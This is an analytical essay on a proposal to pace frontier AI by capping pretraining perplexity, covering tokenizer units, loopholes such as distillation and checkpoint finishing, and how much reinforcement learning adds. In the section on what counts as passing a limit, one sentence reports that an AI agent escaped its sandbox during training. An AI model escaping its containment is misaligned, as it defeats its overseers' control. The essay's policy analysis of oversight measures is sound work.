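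Huang and colleagues tested base models, but labs sell finished models, for which the relationship between prediction and capability is looser. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for the tokenizer. Together these explained 90% of the variation in scores. But at a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Two models whose base models had the same adjusted perplexity, released at opposite ends of the 18 months, would therefore differ by about ten points. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so this difference is equivalent to roughly nine months of progress.

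A model's architecture can also affect what it can do at a given score. In OpenAI's study, some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, and draganover cites GPT-6 Astra as a possible example. It is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing a token. This repetition lets it do more reasoning silently. If two labs had base models at 0.75 and only one model was looped, that model might be considerably better at multi-step problems.

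A model whose score has really improved can still do worse after post-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the open model OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same instruction training, the version pretrained on more text did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The effect is small and the model is tiny by current standards, but the result goes against the idea that post-training only brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

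There is also a mathematical objection. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), Veličković, Barbero and colleagues studied a broad class of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They proved that if such a model predicts some sequence correctly and with high confidence, there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but makes a mistake. They also showed that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity rewards confidence as well as correctness.

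An invented example shows how this happens. Two models answer yes-or-no questions by giving each answer a probability, and we count the one with the higher probability as the model's choice.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 90% | 80% |
| Probability of the right answer when correct | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the right answer when wrong | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.55 | 0.28 |

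Model B makes twice as many mistakes as model A but has a far better score, because its confidence on the questions it gets right more than offsets those mistakes. A limit of 0.40 would permit model A but not model B.

The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Large models learn from enormous amounts of varied text, and the strong correlations in the other studies suggest that perplexity usually ranks them correctly when their scores are far apart. It is much less reliable when the scores are close. This matters for a limit set in hundredths, because a lab's model could stay slightly above the limit and still be more capable than a competitor's model slightly below it. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, but there is no upper bound on how capable it could be.

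The evidence supports a weaker claim than Pachocki's proposal seems to need. Base models with equal scores have broadly similar abilities, especially if they were built in similar ways. For the finished models that people use, the score is a good rough guide to ability only if we also know when and how the lab turned its base model into a product.

### Capabilities that nobody predicted

Abu-Fadel reports that Pachocki also prefers perplexity because tests of particular skills stop being useful as models improve. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the test can't distinguish between them. Perplexity can keep improving until it reaches the limit set by the entropy of the text, and Pachocki says that it has stayed "informative". Its generality also helps with unfamiliar dangers, because a lab can write tests only for abilities it has already thought of, such as helping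 with bioweapons.

Pachocki's September essay supports this point. He calls large training runs experiments and says that their results sometimes surprise OpenAI's researchers and get harder to interpret as models improve. The score is easier to forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on a sample of its internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Kaplan says researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

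Specific abilities are harder to forecast. On eight of Du and colleagues' 12 tasks, performance rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which tested school mathematics and exam knowledge, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. That figure applies to the study's own data and tokenizer and can't be compared with OpenAI's scores. Extending the trend from the weaker models would have predicted no improvement on these four tasks. Critics of earlier work had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, but the threshold remained when Du and colleagues also tried measures that give partial credit.

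Long tasks can produce a similar surprise even when the underlying skill has no threshold. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete fewer than 1% of these proofs. At 99% it will complete about 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. Steady improvement at each step therefore looks like a sudden new ability, and a lab that counts only finished proofs would get little warning.

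Researchers have tried to use smaller models to predict how larger ones will perform on tasks, with mixed success. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing results and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely. Tests already existed for all of these tasks, and forecasting an ability that has no test must be harder.

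Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic, made the point more bluntly in a response to OpenAI's chart, which Mowshowitz quotes on Don't Worry About the Vase. He wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. This is a little unfair to outsiders, who could not have made such a prediction because OpenAI kept the scores private until November. OpenAI did forecast part of GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems before it finished training the model, but that was a known skill on an existing test. Nobody seems to have predicted that expert-level cybersecurity would appear at a score somewhere below 0.8.

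Yudkowsky's remark supports Pachocki's argument for a general measure, since tests for named dangers can't cover abilities that nobody foresees. It also undermines any claim to know where a safe limit lies, because if people could not predict what would happen at 0.91 or 0.76, they have little basis for saying that 0.72 is safe.

The same problem affects Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.7, which he presents as an extrapolation from recent progress. The window is 0.06 to 0.08 below the score at which he reports the mathematical breakthroughs. There is no known reason for capabilities to arrive at regular intervals, although GPT-4 was also 0.08 below GPT-3.5. The next dangerous capability could appear at 0.74, before a limit at 0.71 had any effect, or not until well below 0.68. Pachocki is open about not knowing which capabilities to expect, but he is more confident about the scores at which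 they will appear, with hardly any better evidence.

This uncertainty is a reason to set the first limit close to the best score that any lab has already reached, because labs have some experience with models up to that point. Pachocki does not propose this. Even a score that looks safe today may not be safe after the next improvement in post-training. GPT-4 reached 0.91 in March 2023, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, the following year with a nearly identical score. Thorough testing of GPT-4 at its release would not have revealed what o1 could do, because the training method that brought out those abilities was still in development.

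### If AI speeds up pretraining research

Finally, in a passage that Manheim reproduces, Pachocki argues for a measure that works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". A limit on the score would apply in the same way to a model designed by 500 engineers and to one designed mostly by AI agents. Limits on what goes into a model are more vulnerable to automation. A cap on training compute, for example, would be less effective if AI found ways to train better models with the same compute.

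His forecast is cautious and includes no probability. According to overfeed.news, he says the field "could conceivably" see another avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Lorica adds that he expects AI itself to contribute to the discoveries.

Pachocki wrote in September that reasoning models could already carry out research projects. In a companion post, OpenAI published internal measurements of how much its researchers use coding agents. They cover the median researcher's use from the start of 2026, when it was modest, to mid-August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. They don't show how much of the agents' work leads to better pretraining, since an agent may spend as long on a failed experiment as on discovering a better training method.

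The sharp fall in OpenAI's scores in 2026 does not show that automation has already sped up pretraining. gw attributes the fall to larger training runs and to two years of ordinary human research that OpenAI finally put to use. If gw is right, another such fall would need a new cause, and Pachocki could not predict one simply by extrapolating from the last.

The case for limiting the result holds even if the forecast is wrong. If AI doubled the rate METR measured after February 2026, a lab would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in just over two months instead of nearly five. It would have to stop at the same score either way, but it would have less time for safety research before reaching the limit, and would then have to wait longer unless AI sped up that research too. Pachocki seems to be counting on AI to do so, since he wrote in September that labs must direct their increasingly automated research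 toward alignment and monitoring.

A limit on results stops a lab from training a better model, but not from learning how to train one. A lab held at a common limit would accumulate unused improvements, as gw thinks OpenAI did before 2026, and AI agents could help it accumulate them faster. When researchers met the milestone and the limit lifted, the lab could train much better models very quickly, so the industry would need to agree on the next limit before it let anyone past the first.

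## Setting a limit that means the same at every lab

"We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in a 7 December interview quoted in The Rupture Brief. His November essay gives no specific limit, only the window of 0.68 to 0.70 where he expects new capabilities. If the industry were willing to encounter them under tight security, it might set its limit inside the window instead of above it. Either way, labs would have to agree on the limit before any of them reached it.

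### How soon a lab could reach the window

The time left depends mostly on whether the better guide is METR's slope of 0.156 a year, which Cotra and Denain found after February 2026, or its earlier slope of 0.022 a year. Each cell below gives two times, the shorter for reaching 0.70 and the longer for reaching 0.68.

| Starting score | At 0.156 a year | At 0.022 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 4.6 to 6.2 months | 2.7 to 3.6 years |
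| 0.74 (illustration) | 3.1 to 4.6 months | 1.8 to 2.7 years |

OpenAI's latest published point is for an unreleased internal model that scores clearly below GPT-6.2 Astra. The second row illustrates the calculation from that point, using an assumed score of 0.74. If the internal model is the one Pachocki places at about 0.76, the first row applies instead.

The faster slope leaves even less time than the table suggests. OpenAI already had these models when Pachocki published the essay, so the months should be counted from 22 November or earlier. METR's slopes also follow release dates, and gw cites estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. A model due out in under five months would have to enter pretraining almost at once, so a limit that labs negotiated over the winter might come too late to prevent the run from starting, though it could still stop the run before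 it finished. On the slower slope, the labs would have years to negotiate. If the 2026 fall was partly due to a backlog clearing, as gw suspects, the time available is probably somewhere between the two.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, consider a simple version of Pachocki's idea in which labs train no model with lower perplexity than today's models for at least the next few months. They think alignment, security and society's preparations are already inadequate, so they would set the limit at the labs' current level and don't have to guess a safe number. Someone who thinks today's models are reasonably safe would want a lower limit and would need some way to choose it.

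### What counts as passing a limit

Pachocki asks developers to commit to "not crossing" a limit "on development", but he does not say what event counts as crossing it. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a lab forecasts in January that a planned run will end at 0.69. The score falls below 0.70 in April, pretraining ends in May, and the lab's own researchers start using the model in July. A rule could treat any of these four events as crossing the limit.

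A rule that applied in January would rely on how predictable loss is. A lab can train a series of small models with the methods it plans to use and fit a curve to their scores, typically of this form:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

C is the amount of computation in the run, and E is the level that no amount of computation could beat with those methods. The fit gives E, a and b. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss in this way. In an invented example, a lab's last run ended at 0.76, with E at 0.60 and b at 0.15. A run with 20 times as much computation would end at 0.702, just above the limit. If the true value of b were 0.17, the same run would end at 0.696 and break the limit. A rule based on forecasts would therefore need a margin. For example, it could forbid any run forecast to end below 0.71. It would also have to require a new forecast whenever the lab changed its methods, because the curve holds only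 for the methods that produced it.

During the run, the lab can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and score them on held-out text at any time. It could stop when the score reaches 0.70, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run can usually be improved with little extra computation. In many recipes, the training program makes fairly large adjustments to the weights for most of the run and much smaller ones at the end, and the loss drops noticeably in that last phase. A lab could halt at 0.71 and then get below 0.70 with a short finishing phase. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints, one of the recipes Raschka has compared, can have a similar effect with no further training. The rule would therefore have to limit what the lab may do with a checkpoint after halting, as well as set when it must halt.

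A rule about finished base models would be the simplest to apply, since each set of weights has one score. But such a rule would apply only after the model exists, when thieves could steal it and the lab, having paid for it, would want to use it. A lab that overshot the limit by accident could go back to an earlier checkpoint, so the rule could require it to delete or lock away any checkpoint with a perplexity below the limit.

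July is the date that fits Pachocki's safety cases, which he wants critics to have attacked by the time a model is "first used", but it fits his common limits poorly. A lab could train a model at 0.65, store it, and start using it the day the limit lifted, so the limit would hardly restrict development. The date would also be useless unless "use" included work inside the lab, because a lab could otherwise have the model design its successor.

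The first three dates have an important advantage over any test of a finished model, because a limit on loss can stop a lab while the model only predicts text, before anyone has trained it to act. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool partly because it lets a lab forecast a model's strength. A lab can't give a model hacking tasks until the model exists and can attempt them, and by then it may be able to do damage. OpenAI paused training in September after an agent escaped its sandbox during training, and a test at the end of training would have come too late to prevent the escape.

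The best rule would probably use more than one of these dates. Labs could report forecasts before large runs, stay above the limit by an agreed margin, and lock away any weights that still ended up below it. Pachocki does not propose any of these measures.

### Old models, copied skills and labs already past the line

A lab can improve an existing base model by pretraining it further. For example, it could take one it released a year ago at 0.78 and train it on new data until the score falls to 0.69. A rule about new training runs might not cover this if each round of extra training was small, but a rule about the weights would, however many rounds produced them.

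Continued pretraining could also trigger the limit without a general advance, because of the weakness Toby Ord saw in OpenAI's code test. If an old model were trained further on only code, its perplexity on the test would fall, even though it might get worse at everything else. A test with several kinds of text would reduce this problem, though a model that had improved greatly at code might still deserve attention.

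It is also getting harder to say which version of a model is the base, because labs can add instructions and worked solutions to the last part of pretraining, so some of what used to be post-training now happens earlier. Later training tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, because the model has learned to write answers instead of continuing documents. If a lab submitted a late version for testing, the model would look further from the limit than it was. Scoring every saved checkpoint and counting the lowest perplexity would deal with most such cases.

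Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to handle. Microsoft AI (2026) avoided it for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, but conceded that capability gained by imitation is "faster to acquire". Suppose a lab has a base model that scores 0.69, which the limit forbids it to use. The lab gives this model just enough post-training to write 10 million worked solutions, then trains a second model on them, whose base scores 0.74. The second model passes any test of its own base, although part of its skill comes from a model beyond the limit. The lab has broken the limit if it covers use, but has complied if it covers only the score of the model that the lab releases.

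A rule could close this gap by requiring labs to declare which models supplied their training data and to count those models' scores as well. That would work when the same company owns all the models, but a lab that trained on a competitor's outputs might not know the competitor's score, and would have little reason to disclose the practice if the competitor's terms forbade it.

Finally, a lab may already have passed the limit when the others agree on it. Labs don't publish the scores of most unreleased models, so the negotiators could settle on 0.70 and then learn that one lab had a model at 0.69. Making the lab delete the model would be fair to the others but would give the lab a reason to hide it. An exemption for existing models would reward the fastest labs, and if labs knew about it in advance, they would hurry to finish runs before the start date. A compromise would let the lab keep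 the model but forbid pretraining it further, and would cover only models that existed before the talks began.

If the limit were set at the best score any lab has reached, no existing model would already be past it, but the leading lab would have to stop immediately while its rivals caught up. That lab could be OpenAI, whose chief scientist made the proposal, or a competitor, in which case OpenAI would be free to continue. Nobody outside the labs can tell which lab leads, because the labs publish their scores on different scales.

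### Why tokenizers change the score

The scales differ partly because labs split text into tokens differently. One tokenizer might treat "calculate" as a single token, while another splits it into "calc" and "ulate". After "calc" in a program, a model will usually assign "ulate" a probability close to 1, so the extra token adds very little surprise. It still counts in the average, which lowers the score per token.

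For example, two labs test their models on the same 4,000-byte text. A byte stores one ordinary English letter. Each model's total surprise is 800 nats. A nat is the unit for surprise calculated with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprise | 800 nats | 800 nats |
| Tokens in the text | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.615 |
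| Past a limit of 0.70 per token? | no | yes |
| Bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The two models predict the text equally well, but a limit of 0.70 per token would stop Lab B and leave Lab A with room to improve. If Lab B used a tokenizer that made every byte a token, its score would drop to 0.20 with no change in the total surprise.

The repair is to divide by something that every lab counts in the same way:

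bits per byte = total surprise in nats / (0.693 × number of bytes)

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits. Both models score 800 / (0.693 × 4,000), or 0.29 bits per byte. The limit of 0.70 nats per token over Lab A's 1,000 tokens is a total of 700 nats, which is 0.25 bits per byte, or 0.538 nats per token for Lab B. On the corrected scale, each lab can remove another 100 nats of surprise from this text before it must stop.

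Anthropic is in Lab B's position, which is why Manheim objected to a naive per-token limit. He granted that Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" left room for an adjustment. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting is not hard, which is true of the arithmetic. Pachocki could have prevented the objection by publishing the scores in bits per byte, or by including the test set's byte and token counts so that readers could convert the scores themselves.

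O'Shei (2026) made a broader version of the objection the next day in a note, *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. He wrote that scores also vary with vocabulary size and with the text in the test, even between models of identical capacity. Vocabulary size, the number of different tokens a model can use, affects the score mainly by changing how many tokens a text needs. Bits per byte corrects for most of that effect, but not for the choice of text.

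Labs would also have to agree on how much earlier text a model may see as it predicts. A model that can read a whole project before it predicts one file will do better than a model given no earlier text, because the project shows the names and habits its programmers use. If the rule allowed 8,000 tokens of earlier text, Lab A's model would see about 32,000 bytes and Lab B's only about 24,600. Setting the allowance in bytes would be fairer. Each of these details could change a score by a hundredth or more.

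### The same units on different texts

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves, because each lab measures on its own data in its own units. Bits per byte would give them the same units, but the data would still differ, and some code is much easier to predict than other code. One model might score 0.22 bits per byte on a codebase of standard forms and repeated templates and 0.31 on dense numerical software. If Lab A measured on the first codebase and Lab B on the second, identical models would get very different scores.

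A lab's models may also have an advantage on the lab's own code. OpenAI keeps its test code out of training, and Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes deliberate efforts to prevent contamination. But a model can still learn a company's style from the company's public code. If earlier models from the same lab helped to write the test code, their successors might also predict it better than a rival's model would.

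Testing every lab on public text would bring back the risk of the text leaking into training data, which Weights & Biases gives as the reason standard benchmarks have become unreliable. A model that had memorized 5% of the text perfectly would score 0 on that part. If it scored 0.72 on the rest, its overall score would be 0.684, and it would seem to have passed a limit of 0.70.

Labs usually benefit if test text leaks into their training data, because their models score better. Under a perplexity limit, a better score would bring a lab closer to having to stop, so labs would have a good reason to keep the test text out. They would also have a reason to make their models score worse than they could. The test would still need to be uncontaminated, because an accidental leak could stop a lab that had made no real progress.

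### Separate limits, a shared test or a conversion

According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki names comparison across labs as one of four challenges for his proposal. The simplest response is to let each lab have its own test and limit. Kaplan seems to read the proposal this way, since he describes labs that "individually" use the measure and wait until "their" ability to monitor AI has improved. But Pachocki wrote "our ability", which suggests a milestone for the whole field. On Kaplan's reading, one lab could meet the milestone and continue while the others waited.

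Labs could adopt separate limits within weeks, without showing private code to competitors. Mowshowitz argues on Don't Worry About the Vase that it is fine if scores can't be compared between labs at first, because the path within one lab's family of models matters most. He is right about detecting an acceleration, but this approach is less satisfactory for setting a limit, because someone has to decide how far along its own path each lab may go.

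Suppose Lab A scores 0.76 on its own test, Lab B scores 0.90 on a harder one, and each score may fall by another 0.06. If the lowest possible scores were 0.60 and 0.80, Lab A would close 38% of its remaining gap and Lab B 60%, so the same allowance would let Lab B progress much further. Freezing both labs at their present scores would avoid this calculation but keep their ranking fixed. The weaker lab would probably refuse, because it would have to stop with models worse than those its rival already sells.

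A secret test shared by all labs would come closest to what Pachocki asked for, "some key metric we can track across labs". Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build one "pretty easily". Ivanov shows that most of the technique already exists. He compared open-weight models, adjusting for their different tokenizers, on nine datasets that all date from after the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates their training data ends), so no model could have seen the text in training.

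Ivanov could run the models in his study himself because their weights are public, although he had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. Testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would be harder because the companies don't publish their weights. Either they would have to give the tester access to unreleased models, or the tester would have to give them the text, which would then no longer be secret. Ivanov could not publish his scraped text for copyright reasons, and he warns that anyone who repeats the scraping may get slightly different data. A permanent test would need text whose owners had agreed to its use.

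Labs would also disagree about the mixture. In this invented example the scores are in bits per byte, and a lower score is better.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Prose | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average, half code | 0.420 | 0.410 |
| Average, 80% code | 0.312 | 0.326 |

Model Q is closer to the limit if half the test is code, and model P is closer if 80% is. No mixture is neutral, and each lab could work out in advance which one would leave its model furthest from the limit. The labs might settle this by setting a separate limit for each kind of text and stopping a lab when its model passed any of them, although that would be stricter than a single limit on the average across all the text.

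The test would need new text from time to time, because the secret text could leak and programming habits change. To keep the limit equally strict, the tester could score several older models on both the current text and its replacement and work out how the scores correspond.

The same technique could translate limits between the labs' private tests without anyone sharing code. Each lab would run a set of open-weight models on its own test and publish the results. Suppose one open model scores 0.90 at Lab A and 1.04 at Lab B, after adjustment for tokenizers, and a better one scores 0.80 and 0.92. A fall of 0.10 at Lab A then corresponds to a fall of 0.12 at Lab B. If the same ratio holds at lower scores, a limit of 0.70 at Lab A would be equivalent to 0.80 at Lab B.

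The weak point is that the line has to extend to a limit beyond all the models used to fit it, because the best open models are some way behind the frontier. If the relationship flattened and further falls were equal at both labs, the right figure for Lab B would be 0.82. An error of 0.02 equals more than a month of progress at METR's faster slope. The fit would probably also be loose, since scores on individual datasets did not always agree closely in Ivanov's study, and each lab's codebase is like one such dataset. Each lab would also report its own results for the open models, and a small error in those results would move its limit.

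A conversion would still be an easy place to start. OpenAI and Anthropic could each score the same ten open models next week, which would show roughly how far apart their scales are. A shared test would take longer to set up, but it is the only one of these arrangements that would make a single number mean nearly the same thing at every lab.

### The limits after the first

Pachocki hopes that the first limit will lead to "a common framework for setting successive limits", but he does not say how far apart the limits should be. Equal steps, such as 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66, might not represent equal advances. If the lowest possible score on the test were 0.50, going from 0.70 to 0.68 would close 10% of the gap between 0.70 and that minimum. If the lowest possible score were 0.65, the same step would close 40% of the gap, and a limit of 0.64 would have no effect because no model could reach it.

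Equal steps could also take different amounts of time. Labs would cover a step of 0.02 in about seven weeks at METR's faster slope and in about eleven months at the slower one. After a long wait they might cover it even faster, because they could keep finding better training methods while the limit held. Small steps would keep such a jump small. Larsen and colleagues mention lifting the limit gradually as one way to keep labs from applying all their unused improvements at once.

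But the steps can't be smaller than the error in the measurement. If a conversion between two labs' tests could be wrong by 0.02, nobody could tell whether a lab at 0.69 had broken a limit of 0.68. Steps of 0.05 would be easier to check, but the last step of that size in OpenAI's series ended with a model that could solve open problems in mathematics, which nobody had predicted from the score. A more accurate shared test would let the industry take smaller steps and examine the results of each one before allowing the next.

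## Capability gains that a perplexity limit would miss

A shared test would let labs compare how well their base models predict text, but not what post-training adds, and nearly everyone uses models only after post-training. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomes perplexity as one measure among several but says it misses "at least half the picture". Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made the same criticism in more detail on 4 December and supported it with figures the company had not previously published.

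### How a capability index works

Kaplan compares a base model's loss with the finished model's score on a capability index, a single number that combines the results of many benchmarks. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI built from nearly 40 benchmarks. A single test would not work, because GPT-3.5 would have failed completely on one hard enough for a 2026 model.

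Ho and colleagues describe the method for joining these tests in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It draws on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. In a standard version of the theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

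The number *a* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results at once.

For example, take two invented benchmarks that both have a slope of 0.1.

| | Easier benchmark (D = 130) | Harder benchmark (D = 160) |
|---|---|---|
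| Model with C = 140 | 73% | 12% |
| Model with C = 150 | 88% | 27% |

A third model that took only the harder test and scored 27% would also get an index score of 150. The reference notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* list this as a strength of the method, since nobody runs every model on every benchmark. To keep scores stable, Epoch AI requires at least four results for each model.

Index points have no natural unit. On these two benchmarks, a ten-point gain always multiplies a model's odds of a right answer by about 2.7, but a ten-point gain near 130 may matter much less in practice than one near 180. Epoch also concedes that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. Developers may publish only their flattering results, so Epoch adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards.

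Anthropic has its own version of the index. According to the companion notes *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. The scores are nevertheless close for two of the OpenAI models in Kaplan's argument. o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's index and 142.7 on Epoch's, and o3, the reasoning model that followed it, scores 149 on Anthropic's and 147.1 on Epoch's.

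### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published the loss of Anthropic's models from Claude 1 onward, including three unreleased models. The table gives most of the figures listed by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The losses are on Anthropic's own scale.

| Model | Date | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
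| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 | 130 to 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
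| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.020 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell roughly twice as fast, at about 0.043 a year. Much of that acceleration comes from the internal models. The loss of released models fell only from 0.250 to 0.237 over the same months, which may be why METR found the change less clear at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

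Kaplan's charts also show OpenAI's latest scores, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761 and an unreleased model at 0.732. GPT-6.2 Astra is a good candidate for the unnamed model that Pachocki places at about 0.76. From 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the faster of the two slopes that Cotra and Denain measured, and in about a year and a half at the slower one.

Kaplan names three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss, and says a complete pacing regime would need to mitigate them. Faisal sums up his verdict more strongly, as "the brake would not work".

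### Gains from reinforcement learning

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. Kaplan uses this and similar pairs to show that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds to a model.

| Model | Loss, on its developer's scale | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
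| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the same figures for the OpenAI models, along with Kaplan's conclusion that a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. If labs had agreed on a limit of 0.89 in 2023, GPT-4.5 would have broken it, but GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would have been allowed. So, probably, would GPT-5.2, whose base model scores about the same as GPT-4's. OpenAI could have sold steadily better products for almost three years without reaching the limit.

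The same limit would have ruled out GPT-6.2 Astra, and Pachocki associates scores that low with the new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Nobody knows whether OpenAI could have produced those abilities with more reinforcement learning on a base model as weak as o3's.

According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most. A low loss is good evidence that a lab can build a strong model, but a lab with a high loss may still be able to build one. This is a problem for a safety limit, which is meant to keep capability below some level and so depends on knowing the most a model can do.

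The index scores have weaknesses too. Anthropic tested Claude models in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public one, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists as a limitation of the comparison. This difference could distort a comparison of o3 with a Claude model, but it matters less within one company's series, where Kaplan makes his comparisons. Anthropic also chose most of the benchmarks. Still, o3 also scores higher than o1 on Epoch AI's public index, and their 90% intervals do not overlap (140.9 to 143.7 for o1, and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3).

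It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning itself. Both o1 and o3 write long chains of thought before they answer, so they use far more computation per question than GPT-4o does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode, accounts for 7.6 of the 10.5 points that the Sonnet models gained. Reinforcement learning taught these models to use the extra computation, so the two causes are hard to separate, but a limit on base models would miss both.

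The pairs support Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. He compared GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, which came before and after the tokenizer change that may have made the curve look too flat. Kaplan's four OpenAI models all came after that change, so it can't explain the gaps between them.

But the table also contains some evidence for Pachocki's view. GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4o mainly in size and had no reasoning training, yet its loss is 0.028 lower and it scores ten points higher. Better pretraining did make OpenAI's products more capable, though reinforcement learning contributed more in that period.

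Loss and capability moved together more closely at Anthropic in 2026. Between Fable 5 in June and the internal model in November, the loss fell by 0.025 and the index rose by 16.4 points. The one exception is the internal model from August, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less, so a limit of 0.240 on Anthropic's scale would have stopped the weaker of the two. A gap that small could be due to noise or unfinished post-training. It is much smaller than the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3, and the largest mismatches may have occurred in the years when labs first applied reinforcement learning at scale.

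### How much progress would continue under a limit

Ivanov tried to put a number on the progress that would get past a limit. For his 19 open-weight reasoning models, he fitted an equation of this form:

index score = k + b × log-perplexity + g × release date

He estimated the constants k, b and g from the data. The important one is g, the yearly rise in scores among models with equal perplexity, which was 6.9 points.

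Ivanov compared the 6.9 points with the normal rate of progress. Epoch's method gives a rate of 16.6 points a year for the frontier as a whole. Ivanov applied the same method to open-weight models since the arrival of reasoning training and got 13.3 points a year, with a 90% interval of 11.6 to 14.9. The 6.9 points are 52% of that figure, and he puts the 95% interval for the share at 35% to 75%.

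If a limit had frozen the perplexity of these models and everything else had gone on as before, a normal year of progress would have taken about 1.9 years, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.9 years. Ivanov infers that a limit on perplexity could "at most halve" the speed of AI progress if his results carry over to the frontier labs, which he considers "far from given".

He says "at most" because labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put more researchers and computing power into post-training and longer reasoning, which could speed up gains at a fixed perplexity. His data come from a period when labs were free to improve both stages, so they can't show how strong this reaction would be.

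Ivanov's calculation could also err in the other direction. Release date stands in for everything that perplexity leaves out. If measured perplexity is a noisy guide to the quality of the base models, the equation will attribute part of the benefit of better pretraining to release date, and 6.9 will be too high. Some open-weight labs may also have trained on the outputs of stronger closed models. A limit that slowed the closed models would then slow those labs' models too, and post-training would yield less than it did in Ivanov's sample.

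The choice of test text hardly changed the result. Restricting the sample to a single lab's models changed the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the error bars. Any such subset is very small, since the full sample has only 19 models.

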